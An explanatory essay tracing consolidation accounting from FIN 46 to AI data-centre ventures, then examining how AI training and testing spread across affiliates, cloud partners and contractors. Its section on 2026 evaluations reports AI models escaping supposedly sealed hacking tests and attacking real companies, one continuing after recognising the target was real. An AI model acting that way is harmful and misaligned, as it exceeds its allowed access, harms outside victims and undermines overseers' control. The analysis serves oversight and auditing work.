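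The likely explanation is that expected losses are measured from the average result, not from zero. If a venture is equally likely to make $10 million or $6 million in a year, the average is $8 million. The poor year falls $2 million short, so the expected loss is half of that, $1 million, even though the venture never loses money. A partner entitled to 70% of the profits bears 70% of that shortfall. CIT would have borne most of the expected losses only if the venture had a serious chance of losing money outright.

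Many companies had to consolidate businesses they had never thought of as theirs. According to Ratcliffe, Coors consolidated three joint ventures in 2004, and La-Z-Boy consolidated several independent dealers that ran its stores. CFO magazine reports that 7-Eleven had to include some of its franchisees. Sempra Energy put a $630 million synthetic lease back on its balance sheet. Such a lease lets a company use a property much as an owner would while accounting for it as a tenant. Sempra's controller thought synthetic leases clearly belonged on the balance sheet, but that the case was more complicated for a loss-making British company in which Sempra held less than half the equity.

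FASB's December revision let companies skip the analysis for an entity that was a genuine business. To prevent abuse, the exemption did not apply if, for example, the company had taken a significant part in designing the entity, or if substantially all of the entity's work was for that company. Such exceptions could not fix another limit, which was that the rule applied only to entities. If the owners of a private firm held its premises through a partnership, the firm might have to consolidate the partnership, but if they owned the premises in their own names, there was nothing to consolidate.

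### Selling the slice of risk that counts

A small calculation shows a weakness in a test based on the majority of expected losses. Suppose a bank sets up a conduit, a company that buys loans and pays for them by selling commercial paper (short-term debt that it must keep replacing). The conduit owns $1 billion of loans and has almost no equity, and the bank has promised to cover all of its losses. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

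The bank now has the conduit sell a $10 million note to an outside investor, who agrees to take the first $10 million of losses in return for a high interest rate.

| Outcome over a year | Probability | Total loss | Investor's share | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers repay | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some default | 9% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Many default | 1% | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Probability-weighted loss | | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

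Before the sale the bank bore all of the expected loss and had to consolidate the conduit. After it the investor bears two-thirds, and the duty to consolidate $1 billion of loans passes to someone who put in $10 million. Any note above $7.5 million would have been enough. (The table measures losses from zero to keep the arithmetic short. Measuring them from the average, as FIN 46(R) required, barely changes the split.)

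In economic terms, very little has changed. The bank still chooses the loans, earns the fees, and pays if many borrowers default. If the investor is a private fund that publishes no accounts, the loans may not appear on any balance sheet the public can see.

Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, studied how the sponsors of commercial-paper conduits responded to FIN 46 and its Canadian equivalent. The volume of conduit paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the rule, before any bank had to apply it, and most of the decline came from North American banks, which the rules would affect. These banks also paid for costly restructurings that kept their conduits unconsolidated. The standard method was to sell a small first-loss note, known as an expected-loss note. Citigroup explained in its annual reports that its conduits had issued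 such notes, so an outside investor counted as each conduit's primary beneficiary.

The difference between North American banks and others makes the finding persuasive, because a general fall in companies' demand for finance should have affected sponsors everywhere. North American borrowers may still have cut back more than others for unrelated reasons, but that would not explain why the banks spent money on restructuring.

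Other parts of the market adapted too. Asset Securitization Report's *Market weighs impact of FIN 46* describes talk of a shift to "static" deals, in which the pool of loans is fixed at the start and nobody manages it, though somebody still has to decide what to do when loans go bad. It also reports that the rules could reach too far. Because the calculation included management fees, a manager could be the primary beneficiary of a deal while owning little or none of its equity. The December revision narrowed the circumstances in which fees counted.

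### The bank vehicles of 2007 and 2008

The decline in conduit paper did not last. Using credit-rating agency records on conduits and their sponsoring banks, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez report in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013) that outstanding conduit paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Many of the largest sponsors were European banks, which FASB's rule did not cover, so the growth can't all be attributed to American banks evading the rule.

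When investors stopped buying the paper in August 2007, the sponsors had to honour their guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and that the banks bore most of the losses on the assets. They attribute the structure of the guarantees mainly to bank capital rules. A bank needed far less capital for a short-term promise to a conduit than for the same loans on its own books, and banks with less capital used the arrangement more. Accounting was therefore only one motive, but the finding still matters for consolidation because the sponsors had kept the economic risk.

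Structured investment vehicles were similar to conduits but riskier. They borrowed short-term to buy long-term securities and had only partial backing from their sponsors. Citigroup did not consolidate its vehicles until December 2007, when it promised to support them and brought $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet. HSBC had announced a similar rescue for $45 billion of assets a few weeks earlier.

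An expected-loss calculation was badly suited to this. It weights each loss by its probability, so a severe crisis judged very unlikely adds little to the total. In the illustrative conduit, the bank's possible $50 million loss has a weight of 1% and counts for half as much as the investor's $10 million. The party with the catastrophic risk can therefore avoid consolidating, and a bank can change the result without lying, by being slightly optimistic about the chance of a crisis.

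### Power instead of percentages

FASB replaced the calculation in June 2009 with Statement No. 167 (SFAS 167), which it then wrote into its codified rules in FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009). A company is now the primary beneficiary of a variable interest entity if it has both:

- the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance; and
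- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the entity.

The second condition is much easier to meet than the old majority test. In the illustrative conduit, the bank chooses the loans and could lose $50 million, so it consolidates whether or not it has sold the note. To avoid consolidating, it would have to give up either control over the loans or nearly all of its exposure, and either step would change the actual business.

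FASB explained that the old rule did not always give investors timely and useful information about a company's involvement with such entities. It had also just abolished a separate exemption for "qualifying" special-purpose entities, which held many securitised loans and now needed a workable consolidation test. Companies must continuously reassess who the primary beneficiary is, whereas FIN 46(R) required reassessment only after certain events. Under the 2009 text, accountants must also disregard any term or transaction that has no substantive effect on who has power or bears risk.

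The rule had a large effect on banks. When it came into force in January 2010, Citigroup added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet. Much of this was credit-card loans and conduits, the kinds of assets that had stayed off balance sheets during seven years of FIN 46.

The 10% presumption on equity remains, but only for deciding whether an entity is a variable interest entity. Whoever holds a majority of an ordinary company's votes still usually consolidates it.

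A 2015 update, ASU 2015-02, mainly changed the treatment of partnerships and funds. FASB dropped the presumption that a general partner controls the partnership. For a partnership that is not a variable interest entity, control now depends on whether one limited partner holds most of the rights to remove the general partner. The update exempted money-market funds and similar funds, provided that a company discloses any arrangement to support them and any support it has given. FASB also reduced the cases in which an ordinary management fee could lead a manager to consolidate a fund. These changes make a hired manager with no real stake less likely to have to consolidate.

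### Disclosing what stays outside

Congress had meanwhile turned to disclosure, which did not depend on consolidation. In Section 401(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, it ordered the SEC to make companies disclose all material off-balance-sheet transactions, obligations and other relationships with unconsolidated entities that may have a material effect on their finances, now or later.

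The SEC's rule of January 2003 required companies to describe off-balance-sheet arrangements in a separate section of management's discussion of results in each report. The rule covered guarantees, continuing interests in assets transferred to an outside entity, and variable interests in an entity that provides the company with finance or does leasing, hedging or research for it. It also covered certain contracts linked to the company's own shares, which would have included some of what Enron put into the Raptors. The SEC required disclosure only of arrangements "reasonably likely" to have a material effect, which lets managers leave out more than a literal reading of "may" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would. In 2020 it abolished the separate section and told companies to cover these arrangements in their general discussion instead.

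Disclosure has an advantage over consolidation tests because a company can report its worst-case loss on a partnership without a yes-or-no answer about who controls it. Readers can then judge the risk themselves, but only if the company states its exposure correctly. In 2010 the SEC charged Citigroup with telling investors in 2007 that its exposure to subprime mortgages was $13 billion or less when it was more than $50 billion. Much of the missing amount came from promises to buy commercial paper that mortgage vehicles had issued. Citigroup settled for $75 million.

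### Bright lines or judgement

FASB replaced the 3% threshold with a threshold combined with a calculation, and later with a judgement about who has power over the entity. Accountants disagree about whether this was the right direction.

The best argument for a bright-line rule is that an auditor can enforce it. An auditor can show an important client with a weak case that it has missed the threshold, and a regulator or court can check the same figure years later. Enron is evidence for this view, since even the crude three-percent test eventually forced a restatement for Chewco and Swap Sub, though not for the Raptors, where the problem was substance. Bright lines also make companies easier to compare. When a rule depends on judgement, two companies with identical ventures can reach opposite answers and both receive clean audits.

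However, people who design transactions aim to just meet any published threshold, as Enron did with Chewco's equity. They made expected-loss notes just large enough to take most of the calculated risk. Relying on judgement makes this harder, because nobody knows in advance exactly how much substance is enough, and an accountant who sees the whole arrangement can disregard the parts that exist only for show.

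The record supports a test based on judgement, but it also suggests a good use for numbers. The 10% presumption has not produced an equivalent of Chewco, probably because it works in only one direction. Reaching 10% does not guarantee that an entity stays off the books, so companies have little reason to build a deal around it. Percentages did harm when meeting them was enough to keep an entity off the books.

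A rule that relies on judgement also needs an auditor willing to rule against the client. A power test would have given Enron's auditor more room to find reasons for accepting the Raptors. Recent AI data-centre deals show how the test works when the sums are large and the company strongly prefers one answer.

### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to develop and own Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%. Meta (2025) announced that it would manage the construction and the property. Beignet Investor, a holding company for the funds' share, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, a record at the time according to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*.

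Meta treats the venture as a variable interest entity and does not consolidate it. Meta's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to 31 March 2026 sets out the terms. The partners will share estimated development costs of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes. Meta will lease the buildings from 2029 for an initial four years, with options to extend to a total of 20. It has also given a residual value guarantee, under which it must pay the difference if it leaves a building that is then worth less than an agreed figure and certain other conditions are met. The agreed figures total about $28 billion and decline over time.

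Meta puts its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, which breaks down roughly as follows. The figure for future funding is calculated by subtraction.

| Part of Meta's maximum exposure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Value of its 20% stake in the accounts | 2.37 |
| Initial lease commitments | 12.31 |
| Maximum under the guarantee | about 28 |
| Further funding it expects to provide | about 3.3 |
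| Total | 45.99 |

This total is a worst case in which the buildings become worthless, and Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable. Still, the total is 70% more than the expected cost of the whole campus. Meta plainly meets the condition on significant losses, so its case for not consolidating depends entirely on the condition on power.

Meta concluded that the decisions that most affect the venture's performance are about "remarketing" the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual buildings, and that it doesn't have the power to make them. There is a reasonable argument for this, because Meta has committed to rent for four years and the bonds run to 2049. If Meta leaves before then, the value of a huge campus in rural Louisiana will depend on who else will take it and at what price, and someone other than Meta will decide how to find new tenants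 or buyers.

Critics question whether that is the decision that matters most. Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal, whose 2000 article about energy traders was one of the first press challenges to Enron's accounts, has called some of the assumptions behind Meta's treatment implausible because Meta is having the campus built to its own needs. An Italian account of his reporting, TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, adds that Meta manages the project and takes on risks from construction delays and unbudgeted costs.

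The disagreement depends on how long one expects Meta to stay. If it stays for 20 years, nobody will need to remarket the buildings for most of the life of the bonds, and the construction and Meta's renewal decisions will have mattered far more. Meta's position gives great weight to the possibility that it leaves, yet it has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it thinks a payment is improbable. Both can be true, since an unlikely event can still account for most of the possible variation in an entity's results, and Meta could leave buildings that had kept their value. But both judgements keep obligations off Meta's balance sheet, and an outsider can't check either without the forecasts behind them.

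The auditor, EY, accepted the accounting and gave Meta a clean opinion, but listed the question as a critical audit matter, one involving especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. IFR's *Hyperion irony designed for invisibility now on everyone's radar* describes this as a flag for a borderline call. But deepquarry and McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, point out that nothing in the auditing standard connects such matters with questionable accounting, and that EY mostly repeated the rule. They seem right about the standard, and although EY's note identifies the difficult judgement, it doesn't show how close the decision was.

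The old test might well have required Meta to consolidate the entity. Meta's guarantee would absorb a large part of any fall in the value of the buildings, so a calculation of expected losses could have attributed more than half of them to Meta. That is far from certain, because the result would depend on the probabilities Meta assigned to leaving, and Meta could have paid another party to take some of the risk. The 2009 rule stopped sponsors from avoiding consolidation by selling risk while keeping control. But a sponsor that keeps the risk can now avoid consolidation by giving up a decisive power, and whether it has truly given up that power is a matter of judgement.

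It is unclear whether any listed company will show the whole venture in its accounts. US rules generally bar an investment fund from consolidating an ordinary business it owns, so a fund that invests alongside Meta may report only the value of its stake. Beignet's accounts will include the bonds, but few people who want to know how much Meta owes will look there.

Meta has since used the structure again. *The Clocks on One Building* (Perera, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it agreed to a similar venture in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by BlackRock owning 80%. The venture has development costs of about $14 billion and the same pattern of four-year leases, according to the paper. Perera cautions that leaving a venture unconsolidated is a conclusion about control and does not show whether the debt will be repaid or whether another tenant could use the campus.

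SEC staff remarked in December 2025 that AI data-centre arrangements often involve several parties and need a careful look at who has power, and who bears the gains and losses, over the life of the entity. Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* reports that securities lawyer William Edick asked the SEC in July 2026 for its records on Meta's accounting for the Blue Owl venture. He alleged no wrongdoing in his requests.

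### Outside the accounts, inside the work

This doesn't establish where the AI work itself happens. The $27 billion pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). That list doesn't include servers, so Meta may well own the computers in buildings that the venture owns. When the partners announced the deal, *Story Stocks* (2025) described the campus as a place to train Meta's Llama models. A training run there would be Meta's work by any ordinary understanding, because Meta's staff would carry it out on Meta's model, but the building would appear in Meta's accounts only as a lease and a 20% stake.

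Google's arrangement with the investment firm Blackstone goes a step further, because it involves a new company that would sell the computing itself. Law Street Media reports that Blackstone will put an initial $5 billion of equity into the company, which is built around Google's own AI chips and plans to supply 500 megawatts of computing capacity from 2027. If Google rented some of that capacity to train a model, its engineers would decide what the run did, while someone else might set the company's prices, choose its other customers and arrange its debts. An accountant could properly leave the company out of Alphabet's accounts for those reasons, even though it would hold the machines that trained the model. Edick has asked the SEC about Alphabet's treatment of this venture as well.

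Often there is no entity to consolidate. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contractual commitments, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for servers, data centres and other equipment. It had a further $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet started. Meta discloses these totals in the notes to its accounts, as the post-Enron rules intended, and an investor can add them up. The totals do not identify any training runs or safety tests, because readers of accounts need to know what Meta will have to pay, not what it will run.

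## Where AI work is done outside the company that builds the model

Anyone checking whether a developer's log is complete has to know which other organisations train, run or test its models, and who keeps the records there. Most outside work seems to happen in subsidiaries and joint ventures, on cloud partners' machines, in teams that came from another company, or at contractors. The table shows the usual pattern, though contracts vary and few are public. A model's "weights" are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them has the model.

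| Arrangement | Work done there | Who holds the weights | Who makes the records | Who can read them | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | Research and training | The group | The group's shared systems | The parent | Where the staff are, past purchases |
| Joint venture | Training for one market, owning equipment | The venture, often under licence | The venture | Each partner, as far as the contract allows | Capital, local law |
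| Cloud partner | Hosting training runs, selling the finished model | The developer, and the partner if it has a licence | The developer for the run, the partner for machine use | Each reads its own | Chips, capital |
| Acquired or licensed-in team | Models trained before the deal | The start-up, and the buyer under licence | The start-up | The start-up, and the buyer if the deal allows | Expertise, speed, merger review |
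| Contractor | Safety tests, data labelling | Normally the developer | The contractor for the set-up, either or both for the results | Depends on the contract | Expertise |

### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

A wholly owned subsidiary poses the smallest problem, because its parent can order it to hand over its records. DeepMind Technologies, which Google bought in 2014, is still a British company within Alphabet, Google's parent. It files its own yearly accounts, and its reported income comes from research it does for other companies in the group. The accounts show roughly what the research cost but don't list training runs.

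Since 2023 DeepMind's researchers have worked with Google's other main AI group on the Gemini models, probably on shared computer systems, so a single log could cover everyone's work. But if a rule applied to "the company that trained the model", people would dispute whether that meant the researchers' employer or the owner of the machines. Alphabet consolidates DeepMind in its accounts and does not hide what DeepMind does.

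No partner in a joint venture can direct it alone. In January 2026 TikTok announced a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, to run its American service. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, kept 19.9%, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each. Under the announced terms, the venture will retrain, test and update the model that chooses which videos people see, using American users' data, and will keep the model in Oracle's cloud. This isn't a language model, but a language-model developer could use the same structure.

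ByteDance owns 19.9% of the TikTok venture, just below the 20% at which a 2024 US law would have counted the venture as under a foreign adversary's control. The people who set up Chewco likewise put its claimed equity just above the three-percent minimum, though much of that money wasn't really at risk and Chewco failed the test. The comparison is limited, because everyone involved in the TikTok deal stated the figure openly and the US government approved it. Still, the deal shows that people who structure AI ventures pay close attention to ownership thresholds.

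ByteDance trained the original model, and the venture trains whatever comes after it. An auditor could read all of the venture's records and still know little about how the original model was built, unless ByteDance supplied its part of the history. The announcement doesn't specify how much access either side has to the other's records. This gap comes with the structure, and nobody concealed who would do the work.

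### Cloud partners

Developers rent much of their computing capacity because few could build enough alone, and the companies they rent from often buy shares in them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a typical case. Wealth Professional reports in *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, remains Anthropic's main training partner, and that Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX cover more than ten gigawatts of new capacity. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. All three companies are also investors in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

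Training on rented machines produces two sets of records. The cloud company records which customer used which machines and for how long, because it bills on that basis. The developer's own software records what was being trained, which the cloud company normally doesn't know. If the cloud company also sells the finished model, it may hold or host the weights and keep its own logs of who used them.

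The contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are mostly secret. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, had to compel the companies to answer its questions before it could describe them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which FTC staff published in January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships. In return they received shares of revenue, and some gained rights to be consulted or to exercise a degree of control. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. The investors also received sensitive technical and business information that other companies couldn't get.

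The FTC's staff were looking for harm to competition. They did not accuse anyone of hiding AI work, and their study doesn't settle who should record a test that a cloud partner runs on its own.

A partner can have rights to models the public has never seen. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research include models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. Those rights last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first.

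Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is the best-known case of a partner going outside the agreed process. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint panel, the deployment safety board, to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India in 2022 without the panel's approval. He said some OpenAI staff believed that version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the panel had not reviewed the test beforehand.

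OpenAI's own directors seem to have found out by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee mentioned the matter to one of them after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just briefed the directors for hours without bringing it up.

Microsoft has admitted that the test lacked approval, but deliberate concealment is much harder to establish. Altman may have thought a small search trial too minor to raise, and a spokesman at a company as large as Microsoft can easily be wrong about a two-year-old experiment. Still, this case comes closer to concealment than the other cloud arrangements here, because the people running the test did not tell those who were supposed to review it.

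The records would not have helped the reviewers much. The Bing team had whatever logs the trial produced, while the panel had, at most, a list of the tests it had approved, which could not show whether an unapproved test had been run. Any developer that lets a partner hold a working copy of a model has this problem.

### Teams that arrive without their company

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key people but leaves the start-up in existence. One attraction is speed. A US company making a large purchase must usually notify the government and wait, often 30 days. Buying a start-up's shares or taking an exclusive licence can trigger this requirement, but a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers generally doesn't.

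Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI set the pattern for these arrangements. Inflection had trained its own large language models, and on 7 March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4's performance. Twelve days later its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan joined Microsoft to run a new consumer AI division, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff followed. Press reports put Microsoft's payment at about $650 million, with about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

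In September 2024, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft's taking on Inflection's team together with its know-how amounted to a merger it had power to review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection wasn't a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter. In deciding that it could review the deal, the authority looked at what had moved from one company to the other rather than at the deal's form, much as an accountant might disregard a special-purpose entity that exists on paper.

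Microsoft had gained staff from Inflection and a right to use its models. By default the training records stayed with Inflection, which continued under a new chief executive and began selling AI to businesses. Neither company's announcement of the deal mentioned training logs. The location of those records matters if Microsoft built on Inflection's work, and in May 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft's new in-house model, MAI-1, might use training data and some other technology from Inflection. If it did, part of MAI-1's model lineage (the chain of earlier models, runs and data behind it) would be in the files of a company that Microsoft didn't own, while the people who could explain those files worked for Microsoft.

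The coding start-up Windsurf released its own family of coding models, SWE-1, in May 2025. That July, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and to hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with a co-founder and some of the research staff. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and the intellectual property. Windsurf's records therefore presumably belong to Cognition, while some of the people who made them work at Google, which also has a licence to some of the technology they describe.

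Both deals had ordinary explanations. The buyers wanted scarce researchers quickly and preferred not to wait for regulators. Neither deal shows concealment of AI work, and both companies announced theirs immediately. There is still a gap in the records. Anyone who asked how an earlier model had done in its safety tests, or what data had gone into it, would depend on the goodwill of a company with no further interest in the question.

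A deal can also turn a supplier into something close to an affiliate. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale labelled training data for several of Meta's competitors, and within days of the deal Google was reportedly planning to leave. Google probably worried that a rival now owned a large share of a company that knew something about how Google's models were trained. A log that names a developer's contractors would need updating when the ownership of one of them changes.

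### Contractors and the 2026 break-ins

Testing an AI model for dangerous skills takes staff and equipment that many developers lack. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) lists Irregular, an Israeli security company, among the few organisations able to run advanced hacking tests on these models, along with the non-profit METR and Apollo Research. A developer has good reason to hire such a company, and outsiders are more likely to believe its results than the developer's own.

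In 2026 it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real companies' systems during tests that Irregular built. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to get into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The network was supposed to be sealed off from the internet but wasn't.

Irregular controlled most of the model's environment. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers built the simulated networks, named the fictional target companies and gave the model their addresses. In one exercise, the model played a malicious employee trying to reach a production database. Irregular had checked that the target's name was invented but missed that it matched a little-known real website. The model stayed inside the simulation in most runs but targeted the real site in a few.

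Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations for each customer's models, normally within 48 to 72 hours, and that the attacks on real systems came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a human error and time pressure, and said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended. He has given few technical details.

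On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then decided to check its own records for anything similar. It began reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had ended in a break-in. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection before the search.

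The damage varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It kept going after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the system had nothing to do with the exercise.

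Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's other customers heard in late July, and the news then reached the public in stages. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, which can't be right for Anthropic, whose own dates start in January.

| Developer | When its model broke in | When the developer learned | How it learned | When the public learned |
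|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three models) | From April | 23–24 July | Its own transcripts | 30 July |
| Anthropic (early Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August | Its own transcripts | September |
| Meta | Not published | Probably late July | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| OpenAI | Probably May | Probably late July | Probably from Irregular | By 11 August |
| Google | May | End of July | Irregular told it | 18 September |

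Meta confirmed its case after The Information reported it. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access. The Information had reported that the model also changed something in the other company's internal system. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

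Google's model got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using a public list of leaked ones. Google says the model stopped in each case and had mistaken the sites for part of the test. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had known since the end of July but decided that the break-ins did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed them in September, when Bloomberg was about to publish or already had. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular as saying that this was the issue already reported and that the affected companies had been contacted.

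The Hugging Face attack is a different kind of case because the work was inside the developer's boundary from the start. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that OpenAI ran, through a previously unknown flaw. The Irish Times connects the attack with Irregular, but SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* treats them as separate, which agrees with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also separates the Irregular cases from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

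#### What was in the records

Anthropic's step-by-step transcripts of the runs already contained the attacks that it found. The company's description of the test was wrong, because its own prompt wrongly told the model that there was no internet access. A hash-chained log of these runs could have been complete and unaltered and still included a false statement about the set-up for each one.

A log entry reading "hacking test, sealed network, model captured the flag" can conceal a crime that nobody at the developer knows about. The two victims Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. To catch the error, a developer needs the contractor's record of how the network was actually connected. The question for buyers, according to SC Media, is whether a tester that discovers months later that a test was misconfigured can identify which of the customer's runs used the faulty set-up.

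Anthropic's second search shows how hard it is even to list the runs that should be checked. In September, Anthropic explained that the AI agents it used to find relevant transcripts for its July scan had missed a set that also had internet access. The earlier figure of 141,006 was therefore an exact count of the wrong population. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August because it was putting together files requested by METR, which was about to investigate the incidents independently. One contained the January break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

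The contractor's and developer's accounts also differ on how far the problem went. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. They may mean different things by "scenario", since all the cases involved unintended internet access in Irregular's environments. But an auditor who relied on Irregular's account would look for runs of one exercise and could well miss the malicious package.

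Irregular tested unreleased models for all four competing developers and couldn't show one customer another's transcripts, so it was probably the only organisation that could see the pattern across them. The warning therefore seems to have passed from Anthropic's transcripts to Irregular, and then to the other developers. Google's break-ins in May might have stayed unknown for much longer if Anthropic hadn't investigated.

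It is not public whether Google, Meta and OpenAI had transcripts of their own to search. Such gaps in public information are typical of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers give testers access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely visible, and that developers can strongly influence what a tester examines and publishes. Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes.

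None of this amounts to concealing the tests themselves. Until late July the developers had a gap in their knowledge, which nobody appears to have created on purpose. Google then knew what had happened and chose not to tell the public for about seven weeks. It probably should have spoken up in August, when three competitors had already disclosed the same fault and the public was trying to work out how widespread it was, although one can defend its silence on the ground that the fault was Irregular's, the model stopped, and the victims were contacted. There is no evidence that Google kept the event out of its own records.

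### Has anyone hidden AI work in an affiliate?

None of the cases above shows a developer placing work with an affiliate, partner or contractor to keep it out of its own records. These are a handful of well-publicised cases, so they can't show that this has never happened. A systematic search of company filings, court records and enforcement actions might find other cases.

The absence of a scandal is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do. Products on sale draw attention from users, researchers and journalists that a model used only inside the company does not. The same must be true of a model that an affiliate trains and never sells.

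In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's AI research, separate from its inquiry into the break-ins. It identified three recent models that Anthropic had trained but not released, with runs finishing between July and October, and an older one from 2022. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew these models by different codenames from the ones Anthropic uses internally. The names differed even though the models were Anthropic's own and Anthropic had given METR access, so an auditor comparing a contractor's records with a developer's will have trouble matching models too.

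The closest thing to an Enron-style accusation is that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around US limits on chip exports. Reuters attributed the claim in June 2025 to an unnamed senior US official, who offered no public proof. Nvidia, which makes the chips, replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired products. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's purpose was to get computing power it could not buy openly, but the arrangement would also have hidden any training run on those machines.

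### How the motives compare with Enron's

The need for capital motivates AI developers as it did Enron, though the developers need far more. Using other people's money to meet that need is normal, and most of Enron's outside financing may have been normal too.

These AI arrangements differ from Chewco in what the outsider contributes. Amazon supplies chips, Irregular supplies expertise, and Inflection's researchers could do work that Microsoft wanted done. Chewco supplied almost nothing that Enron didn't already have, except the claim that it was independent.

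A rough check is to ask whether the arrangement would still make sense without the rule it falls outside. Enron's Chewco and Raptors would have been pointless. A developer would still hire a specialist to run hacking tests and rent chips it couldn't build. Licence-and-hire deals do less well, since Microsoft and Google might have bought the start-ups if merger review had involved no delay or risk. The TikTok venture fails outright because it exists only to satisfy a law, though Congress wanted a deal of some kind. Failing the check means the structure was designed around a legal rule, which isn't wrongdoing but is a good reason to look harder at who does the work and who keeps the records.

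AI companies already build structures around legal boundaries. These cases involve rules on mergers, foreign ownership and, in the DeepSeek allegation, export controls. None involves a rule on what a developer must log. Until recently hardly any rule required a log, so companies had little to gain by keeping work out of one.

Kopper and Fastow also had a private motive at Enron, since they made millions from entities that dealt with their own employer. Researchers who move in licence-and-hire deals can become very rich too, but the company hiring them pays, and it has no reason to deceive itself about the price. None of the published accounts of the cloud or testing cases describes an executive with a personal stake on the other side of the deal.

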